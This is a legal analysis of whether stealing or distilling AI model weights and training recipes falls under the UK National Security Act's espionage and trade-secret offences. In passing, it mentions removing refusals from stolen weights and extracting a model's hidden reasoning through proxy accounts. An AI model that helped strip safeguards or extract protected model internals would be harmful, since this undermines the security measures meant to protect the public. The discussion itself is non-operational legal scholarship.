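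The models had their safeguards switched off, so the results are a much better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards. The company also says that it monitors high-risk users and applies stricter limits to their accounts. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines has no account to monitor, and can try to train the refusals away. Selling access to the model therefore does little to weaken the case for restricting its weights.

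Such findings probably make restriction of the Astra weights "reasonable to expect". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes progress in frontier models as changing the risk for all organisations. A month earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents because AI can find old software flaws at enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). After these warnings, it would be odd for the government to argue that nobody would expect the weights of such a model to be restricted for the country's safety.

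There are two difficulties. The first is that the purpose of restricting access must be to protect the United Kingdom, and OpenAI is an American company with customers everywhere. A company that wants to prevent cyberattacks in general presumably wants to prevent them in Britain too, but a court might want a more specific purpose. A prosecutor could avoid this problem by arguing that it is reasonable to expect access to be restricted, since the Act does not specify who would have to restrict it. The second difficulty is that a simulated network is only a rough guide to real ones. Zero Energy had no staff defending it, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These flaws make the results less impressive, but it can be reasonable to restrict access to a model's weights even if the model could not breach every defended network in Britain.

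The date of the theft also matters. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Evidence that justified restricting a model's weights in April may look ordinary by December. If someone released an open-weight model with the same abilities, it would be less reasonable to expect anyone to restrict the older model for the country's safety. But a researcher who copied the GPT-6.2 Astra weights a few days before AISI published its results could not simply claim that the danger was unknown, because OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" at launch.

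The results concern finished models and do not automatically apply to everything else in the laboratory. A recipe for the part of training that produced the hacking ability is a good candidate for protection, but a compute configuration that would speed up the training of any large model is a much weaker candidate. An early checkpoint might have none of the dangerous ability, in which case a prosecutor would need another security reason for restricting it. The same reasoning would apply to a model that gave serious help with building weapons, if the evidence of its ability were as good.

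### A purpose prejudicial to the UK

Section 1 also requires a purpose prejudicial to the UK's "safety or interests". The Act does not define this phrase, but the Home Office notes refer to the House of Lords decision in *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962), which lawyers usually cite by the year of its law report, 1964.

The case concerned six anti-nuclear campaigners who planned to enter an airbase at Wethersfield in Essex in December 1961 and stop its aircraft from taking off for about six hours. To show that their purpose was not prejudicial, they wanted to call evidence that Britain would be better off without nuclear weapons. The trial judge refused to hear it, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld their convictions. Lord Devlin held that the old Act was concerned with "the objects of State policy" as they were, even if the policy was wrong.

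Suppose a researcher gives a foreign government the weights of a model that can hack, because she thinks Britain would be safer if no single country had the best AI. *Chandler* suggests that a court would not let her challenge British AI policy in her defence. Saying that she only wanted the money would not help her either. Lord Devlin thought a person's purposes included any result they knew would probably follow from their act, since otherwise a spy could escape conviction by proving that he acted only for money. The 2023 Act is more favourable to defendants in one respect, because its knowledge test also applies to the prejudice. Hall welcomes this change, since a person could otherwise be convicted while unaware of the wider effects of their actions.

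But *Chandler* is a weaker guide to AI than the Home Office's one-sentence summary suggests. Several of the judges relied heavily on the Crown's long-standing control of the armed forces, and commercial AI is very different from the positioning of bombers. Lord Reid called interference with a military base "a very special matter" and rejected the view that ministers must always have the last word on the public interest. Lord Devlin's reading also depended partly on the word "State", which he took to mean the organs of government, whereas the new Act refers to the United Kingdom. A defendant could argue that this means the country as a whole, although the Home Office plainly wanted to keep the old meaning.

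Lord Devlin also left some room to challenge the government's account of its own interests, noting that "men can exaggerate the extent of their interests and so can the Crown". An official can give evidence of what those interests are, but the Crown's opinion on whether an act prejudices them is no more admissible than the defendant's.

### Is British success in AI a national interest?

If "interests" means the objects of state policy, much depends on the government's policy. Hall notes that government strategy since 2021 has referred to state threats to the economy and to protecting the country's scientific and technological base. Hall also accepts that economic aims such as lower inflation or new trade arrangements fall within the phrase. According to the Home Office notes, one aim of the Act is to prevent foreign states from stealing information for commercial advantage. On this view,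 keeping valuable AI technology out of a foreign state's hands could easily be a national interest.

Hall is uneasy about the implications of this. Winning several gold medals at the 2028 Olympics might be government policy, but Parliament probably did not have it in mind. Hosting a football World Cup might be different, because it affects the economy and Britain's standing. A government ambition to lead the world in AI could be treated like either example. Hall also warns against treating competition between countries as a zero-sum game, in which a foreign company's decision to build its car battery factory elsewhere counts as prejudicial to the UK.

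Parliament could have defined the offence's limits more clearly, as it did for the border powers in the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019, which cover threats to the UK's economic well-being only where they are relevant to national security. Section 1 of the National Security Act has no such qualification. Hall thinks that a 60-year-old case about a military airfield may give courts too little guidance on economic interests, and that prosecutions in uncertain cases could discourage ordinary competition and academic research. Police and prosecutors will therefore need to examine ministers' assessments of prejudice carefully. Green notes in *Is the National Security Act too vague?* (2026) that courts often defer to the government on national security but can also resist broad readings of serious offences.

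A general statement that AI matters to the economy should not be enough to make every theft of weights prejudicial. The loss of an advertising model would hurt its owner but have little effect on the country. The case is far stronger if a foreign state obtains a model that can break into British networks, because the prosecutor can then rely on safety without having to argue about economic policy. In cases between these two, a published policy that identified a particular technology before the theft would be better evidence than a minister's statement after an arrest. Lord Devlin warned that officials can invent a policy to stop a citizen from doing something they dislike.

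Even a very clear AI policy would not by itself make commercial weights protected information. It could show that giving the weights to a foreign state was prejudicial, but it could not change the company's reason for restricting access to them. That reason would change if the government asked laboratories to guard their weights for national security and they tightened their security in response.

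## Thefts that cross borders and companies that receive stolen models

An AI laboratory may have researchers in London, a parent company in California and its weights on servers elsewhere. Section 2 covers conduct anywhere in the world, but conduct "wholly outside the United Kingdom" is a crime only when a UK person possesses or controls the trade secret. This condition does not apply if any of the conduct takes place in the UK.

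A UK person is a UK national, anyone who lives in the UK, or a company or association formed under the law of a part of the UK. "UK national" is wider than "British citizen" and includes British Nationals (Overseas), a status that many people from Hong Kong hold, so an engineer who has never lived in Britain may be a UK person. The London branch of an American company is not a UK person unless it is set up as a separate British company, but any of its staff who live in London are UK persons.

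Section 1 has no such limit, so people of any nationality can commit the offence anywhere in the world. Hall finds it hard to imagine a narrower rule in an age of cyberespionage. The Home Office's *Commentary on provisions of the Act*, part of the Explanatory Notes, confirms that section 1 covers people who access protected information remotely by cyber means. But most commercial weights are not protected information, so a prosecutor will usually have to rely on section 2, where the limit applies.

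Hall illustrates the limit with a foreign national who works for a foreign power. If she is in the UK, she commits the offence by stealing trade secrets from a London-based foreign company, or by hacking from London into a foreign company in Paris. If she acts entirely abroad, she commits it only if she obtains the secret from a UK person or company, for example by hacking into a company based in the UK or getting the secret from a UK scientist on holiday abroad.

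### Five thefts

**An employee in London downloads a model checkpoint from a server in Oregon.** As in Hall's Paris example, some of her conduct takes place in the UK, so it makes no difference who owns the weights or where they were stored.

Prosecution can be more complicated if she downloads the checkpoint in London for her work and decides to give it to a foreign government only after she has moved to Singapore. Her copying was authorised and had nothing to do with a foreign power. The conduct that could be criminal is keeping and disclosing the checkpoint, which all happens in Singapore. The prosecutor must then show that a UK person holds the secret, which is easy if her old employer is a British company and harder if it is American.

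**An intruder abroad attacks a British company.** Section 2 applies because the company is a UK person and still has its weights after the intruder copies them. Renting servers abroad should not change this, since control is enough and the company controls the files even if the cloud provider possesses them.

Hall's phrase "UK-based company" is slightly looser than the Act, which requires a company formed under UK law. A Delaware company that keeps its weights in a London data centre does not qualify. The prosecutor could still argue that the conduct took place partly in the UK, because the intruder made a machine in London send out the files. Hall suggests that remote hacking of UK systems might count as partly in the UK, but that comment concerns the separate offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service.

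In one scenario, a London subsidiary trains a model and sends the weights to its American parent in California, and an intruder outside the UK copies them from the parent. The model's British origin does not help the prosecutor, because the test is who possesses or controls the secret.

If the subsidiary kept a copy, the prosecutor could argue that the trade secret is the information in the weights, and that a UK person possesses that information whichever copy the intruder took. The defence would argue that the intruder took a particular file that only an American company held. The prosecution's argument seems stronger, since section 2 protects information as well as articles. But it would make the section surprisingly broad, because the section would cover an American company's secret worldwide as soon as one London employee had a copy on a laptop.

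If the subsidiary kept no copy of the weights, the case depends on whether it controls them. The prosecutor can argue that it does if its London engineers can copy, move or delete the weights on the parent's servers, but not if they can only send the model questions through an interface that the parent in California can switch off. A contract that assigns all intellectual property to the parent does not settle the question, because section 2 does not mention ownership. The training recipe is an easier case than the weights, since the London team that wrote it probably still has its notes.

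A British engineer in California works for an American laboratory with no British subsidiary and copies its weights for a foreign government. All of her conduct is abroad, and she may be the only UK person involved.

On a literal reading, that is enough, because once she has the drive, she is a UK person with the trade secret in her possession. Section 2 also defines retaining a secret as keeping it in one's possession or under one's control, the same wording as the territorial test. A British thief who kept what she stole would therefore always satisfy the test. A court that shared Hall's view of the Act as an attempt to exclude loopholes might accept this reading.

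There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading. When the UK Parliament wanted the offender's nationality or residence to matter, it used different words. The offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service applies to conduct wholly abroad only if "the person engaging in the conduct" is a UK person or works for the Crown. Section 2 refers to whoever has the secret, which more naturally means the victim. Hall also describes the test as requiring the thief to obtain the secret *from* a UK person or company. Under the literal reading, a British citizen who took a French company's recipe in Paris to help the Belgian government could face 14 years in prison, although no British business had lost anything.

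The narrower reading is probably right, but no court has decided the point. Oddly, under that reading, a foreign spy who copied the weights from the engineer's laptop, where she had them for work, would still come within section 2, as in Hall's example of the scientist on holiday. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer's lawful possession before the theft should count against her as well.

**A visitor is approached at a London conference.** A foreign official asks an American researcher from an American laboratory for her employer's training recipe. If she hands it over at the conference, both can commit the section 2 offence even though no UK person is involved. Hall says that section 2 covers industrial spies and their targets even when their presence in the UK is incidental, and gives the example of foreign businesspeople at conferences.

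The case is harder if she only agrees in London and sends the recipe after flying home, because the disclosure might then take place wholly abroad. Section 18 of the Act makes it an offence to prepare for certain other offences, including the trade secrets offence, and it applies even if someone else will carry out the final act, as the Solicitors Journal's *In defence of the realm* explains. But if no UK person holds the recipe, sending it from California would not be an offence under section 2, and it is hard to see what crime she was preparing for in London.

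The July 2026 legislation gives prosecutors another option if the person making the approach represents a designated body. In one of the Home Office's examples, a designated state-owned enterprise hosts international conferences to learn about new technology and recruit people who understand it. An employee of a UK-based military technology company who knowingly agrees to help it develop equipment, and takes £10,000 up front, may be guilty of obtaining a material benefit from a designated body. According to UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, as printed shortly before it became law, this offence covers conduct wholly abroad if the benefit is provided in or from the UK, or if the recipient is a UK person or works for the Crown. Reasonable payment for lawful services is exempt. The offence has little relevance to AI recruitment so far, because none of the first three designated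 bodies is an AI company. Baker McKenzie lists them as two Iranian-linked groups and Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps.

### The company that receives the files

A company can commit either offence, which is why the penalties include fines, according to the Home Office's commentary. It does not matter which country's law the company was formed under (section 36). The prosecutor must prove the same elements as against an individual, including what the company knew or ought to have known. Whether its links to a state satisfy the foreign power condition is a separate question. If the company did everything abroad, section 2 also requires that a UK person hold the secret. A British victim will normally meet this test because it still has the original files.

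Suppose a new employee uploads a checkpoint from his old laboratory to his new employer's servers and tells nobody. A company can only know things through its people, so whether the new employer knows about the file depends on whose knowledge legally counts as the company's. For decades the main test was whether the offender was the company's "directing mind and will". Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says that test was almost impossible to satisfy in large organisations, because courts found that even chief executives might not have enough authority.

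Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, a company is guilty of any crime that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are managed. A person's job title does not determine whether they qualify, but Baker McKenzie expects the term to include heads of departments (*The new senior manager test*, 2026).

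The employee who uploaded the checkpoint is probably not a senior manager, but the head of model training who told him to upload it probably is, at least in a company whose main business is training models. For the company to be liable, it is enough that deciding what goes onto the training servers is part of her job, even if nobody authorised her to steal. If she only finds the file a month later and lets the team go on using it, she and the company may both commit the offence by retaining it. A company that finds such a file would do much better to isolate it and contact the owner, who can consent to whatever happens to it next.

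A good compliance programme is no defence, although it can persuade prosecutors that a case against the company would not be in the public interest. The company also does not have to benefit from the crime. Osborne Clarke gives the example of a senior manager who diverts the company's own money. The company could be prosecuted even though it is the victim. By the same logic, if an AI laboratory's head of research used her authority over its weights to pass them to a foreign government, the laboratory could in principle be guilty of stealing its own model, though such a prosecution seems very unlikely.

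Section 250 has an exception for crimes committed abroad, but it will rarely help a company that receives stolen weights. According to Travers Smith, all the conduct must take place outside the UK, and the organisation must be one that "would not commit the offence" if the conduct were its own. A foreign company with a senior manager who does part of the work in London fails the first condition, as Reed Smith points out. If everything happens abroad but the secret belongs to a British laboratory that still holds it, the company fails the second condition, because section 2 applies to foreign companies too. The exception is more useful for offences that depend on who the offender is. If a British manager of a foreign company assists a foreign intelligence service entirely from abroad, the exception can protect the company because, unlike the manager, it is not a UK person.

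These rules are new. A similar senior manager test has applied to economic crimes since December 2023, but prosecutors had brought no cases under it by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke. Courts have not yet decided how large a "substantial part" of a company's activities must be, and a laboratory with forty research teams will have many managers who may or may not meet the test.

### When directors are guilty too

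Under section 35 of the National Security Act, if a company commits an offence with an officer's consent or connivance, or because of an officer's neglect, the officer is also guilty and faces the same maximum sentence. Officers include directors, chief executives, managers and company secretaries. The definition of "director" also covers people whose instructions the board usually follows, and people whose interest in the company lets them materially influence its policy. A large investor in an AI start-up could therefore be an officer without joining the board.

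Neglect is the most worrying word here for directors. Suppose two engineers warn the chief executive that files bearing a rival's name have appeared on the training servers, but he does nothing because a product launch is a week away, and the company keeps the files. If the other elements of the offence are present, a prosecutor could argue that the company committed it because of his neglect, even if he never opened the files or learned who was behind the theft. The case would be much weaker against a director who had no warning and had put sensible checks in place, because the offence must be "due to" the neglect.

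An officer is liable under section 35 only if the company itself has committed an offence. When Osborne Clarke's *National Security Act 2023 creates new specific criminal liability risk for managers* (2023) was published, the company's guilt still depended on its directing mind and will, which the firm noted prosecutors had found very hard to prove. Section 250 has removed much of that difficulty. A head of training who commits an offence can now make the company guilty, and a director who neglected to supervise her can then be liable too. Some boards may be unaware of this change because section 35 itself was not amended.

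### Bringing a suspect to Britain

Wide territorial reach is of limited use if the suspect stays abroad. Section 36 allows a trial anywhere in the UK for an offence committed overseas, but someone still has to bring the defendant there. Britain can request extradition, which commonly requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and many states will not extradite their own citizens. A government that ordered the theft of a model is unlikely to hand over the thief. In the California case, American prosecutors would normally have the first opportunity to act, so the doubt about British thieves may not reach a British court for a long time.

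Immunity can also prevent a trial. Hall explains that an accredited diplomat in the UK is immune from arrest and prosecution unless their own government waives the immunity, so Britain can usually only expel them. Their accomplices and undeclared intelligence officers do not have this immunity. Foreign officials may also have state immunity for their official work, although probably not when operating in the UK. A military hacker who never leaves his own country could therefore be legally immune as well as difficult to arrest.

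It is sometimes easier to enforce the law against a company than against a person. If a foreign developer has a London office, the police can interview its staff there and its assets can be used to pay a fine. A developer with no business in Britain can ignore the proceedings with little consequence.

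## What a researcher may keep, remember or rebuild

Section 2 applies most easily to a researcher who leaves with files that her contract required her to return, which the Home Office treats as plainly unauthorised. In its example of the former nuclear employee, the employer had also prohibited the disclosure and taken steps to protect the information. If the researcher signed a form on her last day saying she had kept nothing, she can hardly claim she thought she was entitled to take a model checkpoint. It is much harder to say what she may do with what she remembers, or with what she later works out from her old employer's products.

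### Who can give permission

Under the Act, whether conduct is unauthorised depends on who is "entitled" to permit it. Hall explains that this wording allows for lone inventors, who need no permission to share their own secrets. Someone who works out a new training method at home, on her own machine and for nobody else, can therefore sell it to a foreign government without committing this offence. An employee who works out the same method at a laboratory normally cannot, because the laboratory decides what happens to it.

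It may be unclear who can consent in a large company, and even more so in a university. Suppose a team leader tells a researcher that she can keep her experiment notes, but the staff handbook leaves that decision to the legal department. The team leader had no power to consent, so keeping the notes is unauthorised. The researcher still commits no offence if she neither knew nor ought to have known that it was unauthorised. Her position is much worse if she had read the handbook, or if the team leader advised her not to tell the legal department.

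Hall says that actual knowledge conventionally includes wilful blindness, such as deliberately not asking a question to avoid hearing the answer. Suspicion is not enough for actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge is broader, and Hall worries about naive people because their naivety would apparently affect only whether they are prosecuted and how long their sentence is. If the test produces unjust results, Hall thinks it may be necessary to remove the word "reasonably", or to add a defence for people who did not in fact suspect anything.

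An AI researcher can seldom plausibly say she didn't know her employer's files were confidential, because she has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and worked behind access controls for years. Her knowledge is less clear when the information is something she remembers, because even lawyers disagree about how to distinguish an employee's skill from her employer's secrets.

### Skill and secrets in the same head

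The Act's definition of retaining a secret fits keeping a portable drive much better than remembering information, and it would be strange to convict a researcher for what she remembers. A prosecutor would do better to charge what she did with the memory, such as writing it down, which records it, or telling a colleague, which discloses it. Section 2 does not list "use", although civil law forbids the unlawful use of a trade secret. The omission makes little difference for a training setting she remembers, because she cannot use it in a training run without typing it into a file, which records it.

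The three trade-secret tests contain no exception for an employee's skill. A researcher's unpublished sense of when a training run is about to fail may be unknown outside her laboratory, valuable for that reason, and something the laboratory would like to keep secret. The better argument for protecting her relies on the word "entitled". If civil law leaves her free to use some knowledge after she resigns, she is entitled to decide whether to share it, and sharing it is not unauthorised. Hall reasons similarly about reverse engineering. But the decisions on what knowledge a former employee may use are civil authorities, and a criminal court need not follow them.

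The leading case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, in which a sales manager left a chicken company to compete with it. Mr Justice Goulding divided what employees learn into three classes. Trivial or public information is free for anyone to use. Employees must keep some information confidential while they work for the company, but may use it as part of their own skill and knowledge after they leave. Specific trade secrets remain the employer's, even if the employee has "learned by heart" what they contain.

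The company lost, and lost again in the Court of Appeal in 1986. According to the case digest *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, the appeal judges said a court should consider all the circumstances, and four in particular: whether the job regularly involved confidential material, whether the information was secret enough to count as a trade secret or deserve the same protection, whether the employer had impressed on the employee that it was confidential, and whether it was easy to separate from what the employee was free to use. At an AI laboratory, the first and third will usually favour the employer. The fourth will often favour the researcher, because much of what she knows about training models comes from papers, earlier jobs and her own mistakes, all mixed together.

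How a researcher came to remember something also matters. The Court of Appeal said that an employee who deliberately memorises a customer list for later use breaks the duty of good faith. In a 2011 High Court judgment published by the National Archives, both sides accepted that an employee could not memorise information in his employer's documents for a rival. By contrast, the digest *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis* records that a former employee may freely use information below the level of a trade secret if it is "inevitably carried away in the employee's head". A researcher who spends her last week learning a configuration file by heart is therefore in a worse position than the colleague who wrote it and cannot help remembering it. A prosecutor could even argue that she obtained the secret without authority that week, since her employer let her open the file only for her work.

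The courts have given laboratories limited room to protect what staff learn by making them promise that all of it is confidential. A very broad confidentiality clause should not turn ordinary skill into a secret. In *Printers and Finishers Limited v Holloway* (1965), Mr Justice Cross said that employers who worry about what staff carry away in their heads should restrict by contract where those staff may work next. In *Faccenda* the Court of Appeal added that such a restriction must be reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret or to stop a former employee from exploiting personal influence over customers. A researcher who joins a rival during a valid twelve-month ban breaks her contract, but taking the job does not in itself disclose anything.

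This reasoning can mislead, as the judge in an earlier case, *Ocular Sciences*, explained in a passage quoted in NIPC Law's *Confidential Information and Restraint of Trade* (2007). Current employees' duty of loyalty bars them from giving useful information to a competitor, and it is easy to assume from this that the information is secret. NIPC Law was dismayed that the Court of Appeal was still using the *Faccenda* analysis in 2007. The warning also applies to section 2, because evidence that a researcher was disloyal may help to show that she lacked authority, but it does not help to show that what she took was a trade secret.

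In *Vestergaard Frandsen A/S v Bestnet Europe Limited* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a former employee who never knew her employer's trade secrets was not liable for breach of confidence when her new business used them. Trine Sig and a colleague had left a maker of insecticidal mosquito nets and set up a competing business. A consultant who had also worked for the maker used its trade secrets to develop the new business's net. Sig did not learn of the misuse until the litigation was under way. The court said that taking a risk was not enough to make her liable, and that the law should not put unfair obstacles in the way of former employees who compete honestly.

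Section 2 is harsher on the mental element because it covers what a person ought reasonably to have known. Someone in Sig's position might still escape liability, since she never obtained, recorded or disclosed the secret herself. But Sig was also the new company's sole director, and under section 35 of the Act a director can be guilty if the company's offence is due to her neglect. A defendant could ask a criminal court to consider the Supreme Court's concern for honest competition when deciding what was reasonable, but the court would not have to agree.

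### A learning-rate schedule from memory

The learning rate determines how much a model's weights change at each step of training, and a schedule sets how that rate rises and falls during the run. In many published schedules, the rate rises briefly and then declines slowly. Suppose a researcher's old laboratory found a better schedule. The rate peaks at 0.00027, stays there for 70 per cent of the run, and is halved for 500 steps whenever the data mixture changes, which keeps training stable. She took no files when she left, but she now has to train a similar model for her new employer.

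If she types in those numbers from memory, she has probably recorded a trade secret, provided the numbers are unpublished and make a real difference. They are specific and easy to separate from everything else she knows, and Goulding would have protected them even though she had learned them by heart. Her confidentiality agreement would make it hard for her to claim she thought she had permission.

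Suppose instead that she only tells her new colleagues that it can help to lower the rate when the data changes. This sounds like a rule of thumb that any experienced researcher picks up. Sir Thomas Bingham, in *Lancashire Fires Ltd v S A Lyons and Co Ltd* (1996), contrasted taking part of a former employer's "stock-in-trade" with using one's own professional expertise, and her remark seems closer to expertise. But if nobody outside the old laboratory knew about the trick, and the laboratory spent months finding it, the employer can reasonably argue that it is a specific secret, even though it fits into one sentence. The trick would probably work on a model of a different size, while the exact numbers might not, so the part most worth taking is also the part that looks most like general skill. A criminal court ought to give her the benefit of the doubt, if only because she could not easily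 have known whether she was sharing a secret or her own expertise.

She might also use her memory to decide which settings to test. A full search over six peak rates, five lengths of plateau and four lengths of dip needs 120 trial runs, which would cost £240,000 at £2,000 each. If she roughly remembers the best settings, she can try two values of each in eight runs, for £16,000. The measurements are new, but starting from the old laboratory's result has saved her employer £224,000. Lord Justice Arnold (2023), in *JC Bamford Excavators Limited v Manitou UK Limited & Anor*, explained that a person who receives information in confidence, whether spoken or in documents, may not use it to skip work that others would have to do. Her best reply would be that any competent engineer would have started with the same eight runs.

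If a colleague who has never discussed the matter with her does all 120 runs and arrives at the same schedule, nobody has taken anything. The EU directive behind the British regulations says that independent discovery should remain possible.

### Taking a product apart

The Home Office's notes say that a trade secret includes an article from which someone could derive secret information. Hall points out that this could cover a product on sale to the public, since a sophisticated researcher might extract the recipe for Coca-Cola from a bottle of it. Hall argues that the extraction would not be unauthorised, because reverse engineering is generally a lawful way to acquire a trade secret and a company accepts that risk when it releases a product. Someone who succeeds can then use the secret as they like, and telling others about it is not unauthorised either.

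Hall relies on Arnold's judgment in a dispute between JCB and Manitou, which both make telehandlers (vehicles with a long lifting arm). Manitou wanted to keep secret which measurement its control system used to stop the arm before the vehicle tipped over. JCB's expert said that an engineer could work this out by testing one of the machines, including with its angle sensor disconnected. Arnold held that the information was still confidential where it appeared in a document, because the document would spare a reader the testing. Anyone who bought a machine and did the testing would be free to use the result.

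A researcher who took her old laboratory's configuration file therefore cannot defend herself in a civil court by showing that she could have worked out its contents from the product. Whether the same is true under section 2 may depend on how much work that would have taken. Arnold thought the telehandler secret was worth a head start of weeks or possibly days. A civil judge can protect such a weak secret with a very short injunction. A criminal jury has to decide whether the information was "available" to experts or not, and if an expert could have found it in three days, the jury might reasonably decide it was.

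The question is harder when a company puts model weights inside a product. Suppose a laboratory sells a household robot with encrypted weights stored on board, and a buyer breaks the encryption and copies them. In *Mars v Teknowledge* (2000), a company decrypted the information inside a rival's coin-sorting mechanism. Mr Justice Jacob held that this was not a breach of confidence, because anyone could buy the machine and acquire the skills to decrypt it. On that view, the robot's buyer commits no offence under section 2. But Arnold expressly left open whether *Mars* was correctly decided, and asked whether lawful reverse engineering extends to decryption.

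The directive treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that the law can limit such agreements. This exception may matter for AI because almost everyone who uses a commercial model has accepted terms of service. Hall's discussion of Coca-Cola does not deal with it, presumably because people don't sign a licence when they buy a drink.

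### Distillation through a public interface

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained earlier that year of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, formally warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the models that each company targeted, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

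The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They object to the scale of the campaigns, the breach of the American companies' terms of use, and the methods, which included buying access through grey-market proxies to get round geographic restrictions. They also say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which leaves open whether there was the link to a foreign power that section 2 requires. Their advisory is a security warning, not a ruling on British law. If everything happened abroad and only American companies held the secrets, section 2 would not apply anyway. The analysis could differ if a foreign company did the same to a British laboratory's model.

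Most model outputs are not secret, because any expert can open an account and get answers from the model. A collection of ten million answers is harder to assemble, but the distiller assembled it rather than taking it from the laboratory. Geographic restrictions do not change this much, because the test concerns experts in the field generally, and most of them can still get access. The prosecution's best case involves hidden reasoning. Some companies show customers only a summary of the text a model produces while working through a problem, and the agencies list extraction of this reasoning among the tactics used. Text the company withholds from every customer is not available in the ordinary sense, though a defendant could cite *Mars* to argue that anyone with the skill could have extracted it.

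A distilled model does not contain the original model's weights, because its own weights are different numbers produced by a different training run. The agencies write of extracting "proprietary functionalities and capabilities", but a capability that a company demonstrates to every customer is hardly secret. The laboratory's method of producing that capability remains secret, and the distiller usually doesn't learn it. Similarly, someone could watch a Manitou telehandler for a month and build a machine that stops its arm in the same positions without finding out which measurement Manitou used to stop it. The distiller would have obtained something secret if they used carefully chosen questions to calculate some of the original weights, or if the model's hidden reasoning revealed a training method.

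Whether breaking the terms of service removes consent depends on which term is broken. A laboratory that bans users in a particular country has not consented to their obtaining anything, and someone who hides behind proxies and switches accounts whenever the laboratory blocks one plainly knows that. The case is weaker against a business with an ordinary paid account that promises not to train a competing model and then trains one. The laboratory agreed that this customer could obtain and keep the answers. The customer broke a promise about how it would use them, and section 2 does not list use as an act. A prosecutor could argue that the laboratory consented only on condition that the customer kept every term. A court should be slow to accept that argument, because it would let companies decide in their terms of service what counts as unauthorised under an espionage statute.

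A conviction requires both a trade secret and a lack of authority, so even a blatant breach of the terms of use is not enough if the model's answers were never secret. The campaigns the agencies describe look unauthorised in several respects, but most of what the companies obtained was probably not a trade secret under British law. Hidden reasoning is the main exception. Hall's view of reverse engineering helps the distiller less than one might expect. Unlike the buyer of a bottle or a telehandler, who owns the product, the user of an interface never possesses the model and has usually agreed to limits.

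### After the weights leak

Leaked weights differ because the recipient gets the file itself. Whether it is still a trade secret depends on whether experts in the field can now get it. In *Mustad v Dosen*, the House of Lords refused an injunction to Mustad, which had published its own secret in a patent. Lord Buckmaster said that "the secret, as a secret, had ceased to exist". Arnold explains that it made no difference whether the defendant had learned it from the patent. Unlike the victim of a leak, Mustad had chosen to publish, but under section 2 it does not matter who made the information available.

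If someone posts the weights on a public file-sharing network and they spread to thousands of machines, the weights stop being a trade secret, even for people who have not downloaded them. Anyone who copied them from the laboratory before the leak may still be guilty of the offence, but a person who downloads them a month later is not obtaining a trade secret. The training recipe can remain secret, since the weights do not set out how the laboratory trained the model.

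A smaller leak leaves more room to argue that the weights are still secret. If a foreign intelligence service steals them and keeps them to itself, they remain as secret from others in the field as before. The same is probably true if a thief offers them to a few buyers on a criminal forum for £500,000, because an offer that few can afford, from someone with no right to sell, does not make the weights available to experts generally. Suppose instead that the file sits on a public website for three hours and 200 people download it before the site removes it. The weights were available during those hours, but if none of the 200 passes them on, the laboratory could argue that they have become secret again. Section 2 is worded in the present tense, which gives that argument some support.

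Section 1 works differently because its definition of protected information does not depend on what experts know, so information can stay protected after a leak. Hall gives the example of the names of police officers who work with the intelligence agencies, which can still do harm if they are passed on after being published once. Similarly, if the weights of a model that detects submarines appear on a public website, the Ministry of Defence will still want to stop further copying, since not every hostile navy will have found them. If the weights were already widely available, an engineer who downloaded the file and sent it to a hostile navy could not commit the section 2 offence, but she could still commit the section 1 offence if she knew, or ought to have known, that her purpose was prejudicial to the UK.

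Read literally, this protection might never end, because the Ministry could restrict access to its own copy for decades after everyone else had one. A court might well resist that result where it is no longer realistic to expect access to be restricted. The prosecution would also find it harder to prove a prejudicial purpose if the engineer knew that the foreign navy could already download the file. Proving that purpose would be easier if she had explained how to run the model or which submarines it misses, since neither would necessarily have leaked with the weights.

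## Showing the foreign power condition for a departing researcher

A researcher who leaves with unreleased weights and no permission has met most of the requirements of section 2, but the prosecutor still has to connect her to a foreign power. Under section 31 of the Act, the prosecutor can do this by proving either that she acted for a foreign power or that she acted on her own, intending to benefit one. Hall calls these the tasked and untasked forms of the condition.

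### Acting for a foreign power

In the tasked form, the researcher acts "for or on behalf of a foreign power". Section 31 lists four situations that count: the foreign power instigates the conduct, directs or controls it, provides financial or other assistance "for that purpose", or collaborates in it or agrees to it. The Home Office describes this list as non-exhaustive, so a court could accept other situations. The Act also requires that the researcher knows she is acting for a foreign power, or ought reasonably to know it from other things she knows.

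The words "for that purpose" matter because many researchers have taken a foreign government's money at some point. If a ministry paid for the departing researcher's doctorate ten years ago, that money was not for copying a checkpoint. If the same ministry buys her a plane ticket after she tells it what is on her drive, its money supports the handover. Hall notes that foreign governments also fund well-known charities and lend them conference venues. When this came up in Parliament, the government answered that meeting the condition is not wrongful in itself. Hall agrees, but adds that some offences under the Act require very little else.

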